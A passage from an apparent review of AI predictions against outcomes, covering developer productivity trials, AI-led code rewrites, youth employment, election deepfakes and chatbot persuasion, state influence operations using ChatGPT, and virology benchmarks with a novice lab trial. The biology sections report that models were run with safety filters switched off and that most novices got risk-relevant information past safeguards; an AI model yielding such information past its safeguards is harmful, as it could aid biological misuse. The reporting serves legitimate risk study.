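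Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of these problems. The newest model it tested dates from September 2025. The tasks were also small, with human fixes changing about 17 lines on average, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that a model could build or rebuild a large program.

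### The follow-up that developers would not complete

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect, and *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) criticises posts that presented the 18% as an established gain.

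The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because METR might have told them to do those tasks without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

If developers hold back tasks from a trial, the results can miss much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't change the rest. AI would save 25 of the 100 hours, or 25%. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial covers only seven tasks, and AI saves 10 of the 70 hours, or 14%.

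METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how many hours they had spent on any one task. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large gains. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than in its raw results. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that newer models materially speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

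The refusals are strong evidence that developers had adopted AI, but weaker evidence that it made them faster, because the developers in the first trial had also believed the tools helped them.

By November 2026 METR was trying another method. It gave all participants the same task, speeding up a program that trains an AI model, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up over the older model, on top of whatever that model already contributed. Participants could not hold back tasks, but this was a pilot with a single task whose result is unusually easy to measure. METR studies programmers partly because faster programming could speed up AI research, the subject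 of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Two rewrites in 2026

Programmers have long considered it a bad idea to rewrite a large program from scratch, because it takes months or years and users notice no difference even when it succeeds. Several companies still did such rewrites in 2026.

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes caused many of its crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved the whole program to Rust in 11 days in May, using an early version of Claude Fable 5.

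Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others searched it for bugs, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 instances ran at a time. About two minutes into the main run, they began to undo each other's work, and he had to change their instructions.

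None of the new code worked at first. Claude spent days fixing errors, first to get the program running and then to get it through Bun's existing tests. In the first full test run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner accepted the new version once every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year, about 100 times the 11 days he spent on it. This is only a guess, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But the new version is in use. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had run on it since June, and Willison (2026) supports this, having found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code.

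GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, also used its Copilot agent to rewrite the agent's underlying software in Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, gives the most detailed account. The new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about 14.5 weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by Toub's accounting, the AI use cost around $120,000 and he spent three weeks of his own time. He thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

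GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues of the engineer, Toub, reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software. Even with that review, no human read all 800,000 lines.

Neither rewrite replaced a team that would otherwise have done the job. Sumner's realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub as writing that agents "made an entire category of project feasible". Much of the early benefit therefore came as extra software, which would not appear in employment figures.

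### Why tasks with automatic checks came first

A hundredfold saving in engineers' time is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate of 18% until one looks at who checks the work. Suppose an AI agent has a 30% chance of getting a task right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the agent can keep trying without help, and its chance of success within ten attempts is

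$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

Without such a check, a person has to read every attempt, which could easily take longer than doing the task. The developers in METR's first trial were in roughly this position, because they had high standards for their code and tests could check only some of them.

The quality of the check matters as well. If a model's answers are correct with probability $p$ and the check wrongly accepts a share $q$ of the bad ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

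$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

If 30% of a model's answers are correct, and a check accepts all of those along with 10% of the wrong ones, 81% of the accepted answers will be correct. If the check accepts 40% of the wrong answers, that falls to 52%. SWE-bench has a limited set of tests for each repair, while Bun's tests make more than a million checks on each type of computer. Bun's tests also did not depend on the language it was written in, so the old program could serve as an exact description of what the new one should do. GitHub used Copilot's existing tests in the same way.

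Automatic checks help in training too. A developer can reward a model whenever its code passes a test, much as AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games. Models have therefore had far more practice at problems with a definite answer than at other problems.

Even Bun's tests did not catch every fault. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One arose because the Zig version had put a necessary step inside a safety check. Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program, so the step disappeared there, although everything worked in the version programmers use for testing. Engineer's Codex says that agents tend to miss an old program's hidden behaviour.

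New products are harder for agents to build than copies of existing ones, because people often find out what they want only by trying things. Agents can do more than copy, though. OpenAI describes a team of three engineers who started from an empty project and had about a million lines of AI-written code five months later. But a line count is a poor measure of value, and the engineers still had to decide what to build. Writing code is only part of a programmer's job, so the gains from automating it are limited, as they are in radiology.

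### Young programmers and other new workers

The most discussed evidence on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 16% relative to the less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks in place of people instead of helping them, and they remained when the researchers left out technology firms.

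The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses data up to June. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the gap on the revised measure grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The gap is a difference between two groups, and most of it comes from firms hiring fewer beginners, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI.

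There are two obvious rival explanations. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) asks whether this alone explains the shortage of jobs. Interest rates also rose from near zero in early 2022 to over 5% in 2023, which made investors less willing to pay for growth. Both would reduce hiring of programmers, and a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group most, because its members get older and nobody replaces them. The timing also favours these explanations for the first part of the decline, since models that could solve only 4.4% of SWE-bench in 2023 were unlikely to replace many programmers.

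Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a good reply in 2025. They compared workers within the same firm, so a company that cut back on everyone would not produce the gap. Firms may still have over-hired programmers in particular. The 2026 revision weakens the reply because the results now depend more on the choice of statistical model after controlling for each firm's overall hiring. The researchers also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that part of it began before generative AI was common, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys.

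But the gap kept growing in 2025 and 2026, long after the pandemic and after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024. Over-hiring should explain less of the gap each year and AI more. The early decline probably owes more to interest rates and over-hiring than to AI. AI is a more plausible cause of the recent widening, though nobody has convincingly separated the effects.

Broader employment statistics show much less change. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how quickly the mix of occupations in the US changes and compares it with earlier periods such as the spread of the internet. In October 2025 it found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release, and noted that the mix had started to change slightly faster before the release. This is evidence against mass displacement, but programmers hold only about 1% of US jobs, so even a severe fall in employment among young programmers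 would barely change the overall mix.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines the group most people worry about. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had feared that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years. In June, July and August 2026, unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

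These results can be true together. If a fifth of graduates would normally enter exposed occupations and 19% of those jobs disappear, 3.8% of graduates are affected. If three quarters of them find other work, unemployment among graduates rises by about one percentage point, which a survey could easily miss. Those who find other work might earn less or do work they did not train for, which an unemployment rate would not show.

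Overall demand for programmers may even be recovering. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software job listings had risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related positions, while employment among young developers had fallen by 20%. Delay could explain part of the difference, since listings show what firms want now and employment reflects several years of hiring. But one would also expect this difference if AI does the small, well-defined tasks that firms used to give beginners and still needs an experienced person to direct it.

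### Which predictions were wrong and which were early

AI tools in early 2025 slowed down the developers METR studied, although experts had expected the tools to save developers nearly 40% of their time. Large gains came later than expected, and appeared first in work that a computer could check.

Amodei's forecast about code was too early for the industry as a whole. In February 2026, eleven months after he made it, Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub. That figure excludes other AI tools and AI-written code that people pasted in under their own names, but the true share was surely far below "essentially all". The forecast was about right for a few teams. The three engineers at OpenAI used AI for practically everything from the start of a project that began no earlier than August 2025.

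Any rise in graduate unemployment in 2026 was smaller than feared, and too small for Fairlie and Wu to detect. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs runs until 2030, so it cannot yet be judged. The gap in ADP's data is in the direction he predicted, but it would have to grow much larger and spread well beyond the most exposed occupations to approach half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

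## Machine-written text and election disinformation

A propaganda campaign, like a weapons plot, needs only a few willing people, so one might expect language models to affect elections sooner than jobs.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening line with several fluent paragraphs, but held back the full version. OpenAI said people might misuse such models, for example to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam.

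OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full size and the May version about a quarter. A half-size version followed in August and the full model in November. Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse and let outside researchers study the model. In one study, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above 6.72 for the half-size version, so there was little reason to keep withholding the full model. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", according to The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

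Delaying GPT-2's release had little downside, but it can't explain why the feared flood of fake news didn't appear over the next few years, because anyone could download the model from November 2019. In 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a far more powerful model, which prompted similar warnings.

### Forecasts and counts for 2024

The warnings peaked before the 2024 elections. In January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. According to the free-speech group FIRE, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned in July that deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video) could mislead voters in a close US election. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election".

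Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of AGI as a milestone, had predicted in 2023 that nothing of the kind would happen. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they checked every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, using a photo editor or a voice actor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI.

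Fakes made by ordinary editing, known as "cheap fakes", outnumbered AI-made content by seven to one in documented misinformation about the US election, and by more than twenty to one in Bangladesh. One such clip slowed down Kamala Harris's speech to make her sound drunk or confused.

Other counts were also low. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the UK, French and European Parliament elections, and no clear sign that they had changed a result.

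These counts include only what somebody noticed. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, collected 231 deepfakes from social media around the US election alone, about three times WIRED's total for the whole world. Private messages and phone calls are even harder to monitor. The best-known US case was a robocall that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary, and nobody knows how many listeners followed its advice. But the counts would have to miss an enormous amount of activity to hide disruption on the scale forecasters described, so the verdict for 2024 is *came smaller*.

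### Cheap fakes and scarce attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in advance, in *Misinformation reloaded?*, that the fears were overblown. They addressed the worries that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to each reader.

On quantity, they argue that false stories were never in short supply. People have limited attention, and most give little of it to misinformation, so additional stories mainly compete for the same small audience. As for quality, a crude fake works well enough on people who already want to believe it, and a polished one can look less authentic than a shaky phone video. Tailoring messages requires data about individual voters and a way to reach them, which a language model does not provide. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Simon worked, adds in its summary that most recipients pay too little attention to political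 messages for tailoring to matter much.

The gain from machine-written text is limited by the same arithmetic as the gain from faster reading in radiology. If production is 10% of the cost of reaching a voter, making it free lets the same budget reach only about 11% more voters (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11), because the rest of the cost is distribution.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case, with more emphasis on the demand for misinformation. They argue that successful misinformation mostly reaches partisans who already agree with it, so it rarely changes votes. They concede that this applies best to polarised countries where the main parties are about equally good at reaching voters.

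*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the rarity of deceptive deepfakes. It found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because a hidden fake that attacks an opponent could bring lawsuits and damage their reputations. If so, the shortage of deceptive fakes depends partly on laws and norms and could end if those weakened, which an explanation based on cost alone would not predict.

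### Experiments in which chatbots changed minds

The argument from scarce attention could hold even if a message is very persuasive once someone reads it. In 2025 researchers found that conversations with chatbots could be very persuasive.

The largest study was *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). About 77,000 people in the UK took part, and 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Talking to a model changed people's views 41% to 52% more than reading a short message it had written. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and those who had initially disagreed by about 26. A month after some of the ordinary conversations, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

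Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive, as Simon and colleagues would have expected. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Effects on support for candidates were smaller. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a model about two months before the 2024 election. The model argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by around 10 points, perhaps because fewer of them had firm opinions about the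 candidates.

These effects are large for political persuasion, and they are evidence against the claim that AI-written arguments are harmless because they change nobody's mind. But the researchers paid participants to have the conversation. Someone at home can close the chat, and will also see news, advertisements and posts from the other side. The experiments also measured what people said about issues and candidates, which may change more easily than how they vote.

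The main difficulty is getting people to talk to the chatbot. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center they had used one for information about the 2026 election. If a conversation moved all of them by 4 points in the same direction, the average US adult would move by 0.32 points, and by only 0.13 points a month later if 40% of the effect lasted. Even this estimate is high, because people mostly ask chatbots factual questions, such as when the election is, and much less often ask whom to vote for.

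In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used experiments with 10,417 people to estimate what a chatbot campaign would cost, including the cost of reaching voters. They estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning, but judged that ordinary methods were much easier to expand. By these estimates, a chatbot is a somewhat better campaign tool, which is far from what was predicted in 2024.

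Getting people's attention may become easier because they increasingly turn to AI systems on their own. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race, and about two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary. Campaigns have started trying to influence AI answers about their candidates. An AI company that wanted to favour a candidate would have an audience without paying for one, and this seems to be the situation where the experimental results would apply best.

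### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns and their allies spent about $50,000 promoting AI-generated political ads in the 2024 cycle. For the 2026 midterms they spent $187 million, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Franz and Ridout (2026) point out in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that many of the ads do not disclose that they use AI.

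By October, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 such ads worth $137 million, or roughly $620,000 per ad. Anyone who can spend that much on an ad could always afford actors and video editors. AI may have made the ads quicker to produce, but campaigns still had to pay to get them seen.

Some of the ads were grotesque. Xinhua describes one that showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, with the slogan "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater." Few viewers can have mistaken this for news footage. The forecasters of 2024 had mostly worried about fabricated evidence from hidden sources, but the midterms brought expensive attack ads from political groups.

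AI-generated political ads did not sway voters, according to Javaid (2026). Republicans lost up and down the ballot, and James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. These results alone are weak evidence that the ads had no effect, because Democrats did well across the country and Talarico might have won by more without the ads. Campaigns also tend to attack the opponents they fear most, so heavily deepfaked candidates would often win even if the ads worked. To measure the effect, a campaign would need to withhold its ads from randomly chosen areas and compare the votes.

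The chatbots were fairly reliable about the election. Bode and Groome report that those that answered questions about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, but less often in Spanish. In tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, they also consistently rejected conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines and mass fraud. But Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

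### A Russian and an Iranian operation

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. It rates the campaigns on a six-point scale of how far their content spreads beyond their own accounts.

The Russian operation scored 5, the highest rating OpenAI had given. Its operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, with local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting falsehoods spread so widely that fact-checkers addressed them and officials publicly denied them, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

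In May, by their own account, the Russian operators posed as a Peruvian education authority and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. At least one school reportedly did. After a Polish outlet covered it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for Bandera's supporters. The plan depended much more on knowledge of an old grievance and a convincing sender's address than on AI. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that fake material was a minority of the Russians' AI use, and that they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Those reports took credit for events the operators had not caused.

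The Iranian operation tried two methods. Its operators generated batches of social media comments, the mass-produced text that people had feared since GPT-2, but these drew few likes or replies. They also invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. OpenAI rated the comments 2 and the articles 4, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

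This mostly supports Simon and colleagues, since the operators reached people through real news outlets that already had audiences. But AI helped them do it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. Better text can therefore help a propagandist writing in a foreign language get distribution, so text quality and distribution are less separate than the argument from scarce attention implies.

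### Influence that works without being noticed

OpenAI can describe only operators who use its models and get caught. A more careful group could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no AI company would see it. OpenAI also often cannot tell what an operation achieved. In an earlier case, it judged that the public posts had little reach but did not have enough evidence to assess the operation's covert activity.

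Election results would not reveal a small effect either. An operation that moved half a percentage point of voters from one candidate to the other would change the margin by a full point. That could decide a close state such as Wisconsin, which Joe Biden won by about 0.6 points in 2020. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, a pollster would need to survey about 157,000 people before it and another 157,000 afterwards, while ordinary polls survey around a thousand. The pollster would still have to show that the operation, rather than something else in the news, had caused the shift.

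The evidence is enough to rule out AI disinformation dominating the elections of 2024 or 2026, but whether it ever changed the result of a close election *cannot yet be judged*.

### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

The same tools have done clearer damage when the harm does not depend on reaching a mass audience. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. The criminals only had to fool one person during one meeting. Four of the 78 cases in WIRED's election database were also financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the first case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are about scams. As with impostor scams, the national totals do not show how much AI has added.

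The growth of sexual deepfakes is easier to see. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, identified 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better detection may account for some of the increase, but surely not for most of it. Before AI, few abusers had the skill and time to make a convincing fake video of this kind, so here the difficulty of production did limit the supply, and AI removed that limit. Sexual deepfakes can also do harm without deceiving anyone, as when a teenager's classmates pass round a nude picture of her that they all know is fake.

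## Virology tests and biological weapons

Karnofsky's main example of an if-then commitment concerned a model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon. In April 2025, results from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) suggested that AI systems already had much of the practical knowledge such a coach would need. Researchers, mainly from the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, designed the test to measure how well someone can troubleshoot complicated laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists who took it, even though the virologists answered questions in their own specialities.

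### How the virology test works

The VCT covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. According to the report, the full benchmark has 279 questions, 172 of which require images.

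Questions in this format offer four to ten statements, and a correct answer must identify every true one. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They averaged 22.1%, Chow reported in TIME (*Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic*). *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports that o3 scored twice as high as the experts on the questions without images. The top model score on those questions had more than quadrupled since late 2022.

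All-or-nothing marking makes such gaps look larger than they are. If a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is $r^5$. A model that judged 85% of statements correctly would therefore score 44%, double the 22% scored by experts who judged 74% correctly. Real statements are not independent, but o3's lead probably reflects only a moderate advantage in knowledge.

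### The forecast of epidemic risk

Before anyone knew this result, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how much such a result would matter. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025, reports their answers. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two.

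Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then described 13 things that AI might be able to do by early 2026 and asked for a new estimate assuming each one. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

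Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio checked, o3 already had.

Experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk, although the institute asked about these in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median expert put the risk there at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders. The AI safeguards also required the most advanced models to be proprietary. This scenario does not match the real world, where developers still release powerful models that anyone can download and modify.

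The experts' 1.5% was an estimate for the world they imagined when asked to suppose that AI would reach the milestone by early 2026. Someone who had expected it after 2030 would reasonably have pictured AI advancing much faster than expected in every respect, possibly with far more capable models. But o3 reached the milestone while remaining unreliable at many other things, so the survey doesn't show that the risk rose fivefold once o3 passed the test.

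A later survey fits this reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the institute's survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, conducted months after o3's result. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. A quarter of respondents gave estimates of 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. The group differed from the one in the earlier survey, and some members may not have known about o3's score. Still, the median would probably have been higher if experts had really believed that the VCT milestone by itself multiplied the risk by five.

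### Why a quiet year is weak evidence

Most of the earlier predictions, such as Hinton's about radiologists, were that something would probably happen, so it counted against them when it did not. The prediction here was of a small annual risk. If the risk is 1.5% a year, 98.5% of years will pass without an epidemic of this kind, and if it is 0.3%, 99.7% will.

Suppose someone thinks these two figures equally likely to be right and then sees a year without such an epidemic. The probability that 1.5% is the right one becomes

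$$\frac{0.985}{0.985+0.997} \approx 49.7\%$$

The probability would still be 47% after ten quiet years. It would take more than 240 quiet years to fall to 5%, and AI will change every year during that time.

The difference still matters. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 1.5% gives a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic, compared with 3% for a yearly risk of 0.3%. The forecast covers only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so the extra 1.2 percentage points mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

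An epidemic would be much stronger evidence than a year without one. It is five times as likely under the higher figure, so someone who had thought the two figures equally likely would become 83% confident in the higher one. But investigators might never agree that people had caused the epidemic, as the argument over the origin of Covid-19 shows. The institute's later survey also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, and an accident might have nothing to do with a chatbot.

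The forecast was for 2028, so it cannot be judged yet, and it will probably remain unsettled at the end of that year. Researchers can learn more, and sooner, by testing whether a model's knowledge of virology helps anyone do laboratory work.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The best such test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone in the laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks.

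Participants attempted five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless and could not replicate by itself. Staff gave safety training and stated the goal of each task, but not how to reach it. Participants had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group used the leading models of the time, including o3, with the companies' biological safety filters switched off.

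Hong and colleagues had announced in advance that they would judge the trial by how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task:

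| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant either, though the one for growing cells came close. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group grew cells successfully, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

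Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. But the estimate is a better summary than "no effect", because the evidence leans towards a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

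The main comparison could not rule out a fairly large benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, one or two more by chance could change the result. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. That chance would have been 73% if AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%.

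The result still surprised the 77 forecasters in the second survey, whose median prediction had been that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists did worst, with guesses of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters guessed 8% and 16%. Among the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey, the median estimate of the outbreak risk in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the real figures, though almost half did not change their estimates.

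Experts greatly underestimated how soon models would match a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which they did not expect until after 2030, but overestimated how much models of that ability would help a beginner in the lab. Models from mid-2025 gave novices less help than expected.

### Gains on screen and mistakes in the laboratory

AI from the same period helped novices far more with biology problems they could solve at a desk. Zhang and colleagues tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on questions from eight benchmarks, including the VCT, and allowed them up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

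That is a big effect, but the study was small. Ten people without scientific training answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. As in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. But these novices still improved a lot, unlike the people in the Oxford trial. They had hours for each problem and could compare several models' answers. Nearly 90% of them reported little difficulty getting risk-relevant information despite the models' safeguards.

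The contrast with the laboratory trial arises partly because AI provides knowledge while laboratory work depends on manual skill, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that this is not the full explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and the think tank RAND, they read the trial participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task, the only one where the AI group did worse.

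Only 29 people in the AI group used a combination of DNA pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as requesting the right pieces, which implied a success rate of 21% and made clumsy laboratory work seem to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Choosing the pieces means comparing sequences on a computer, which takes no manual skill, and the models often gave bad advice about it.

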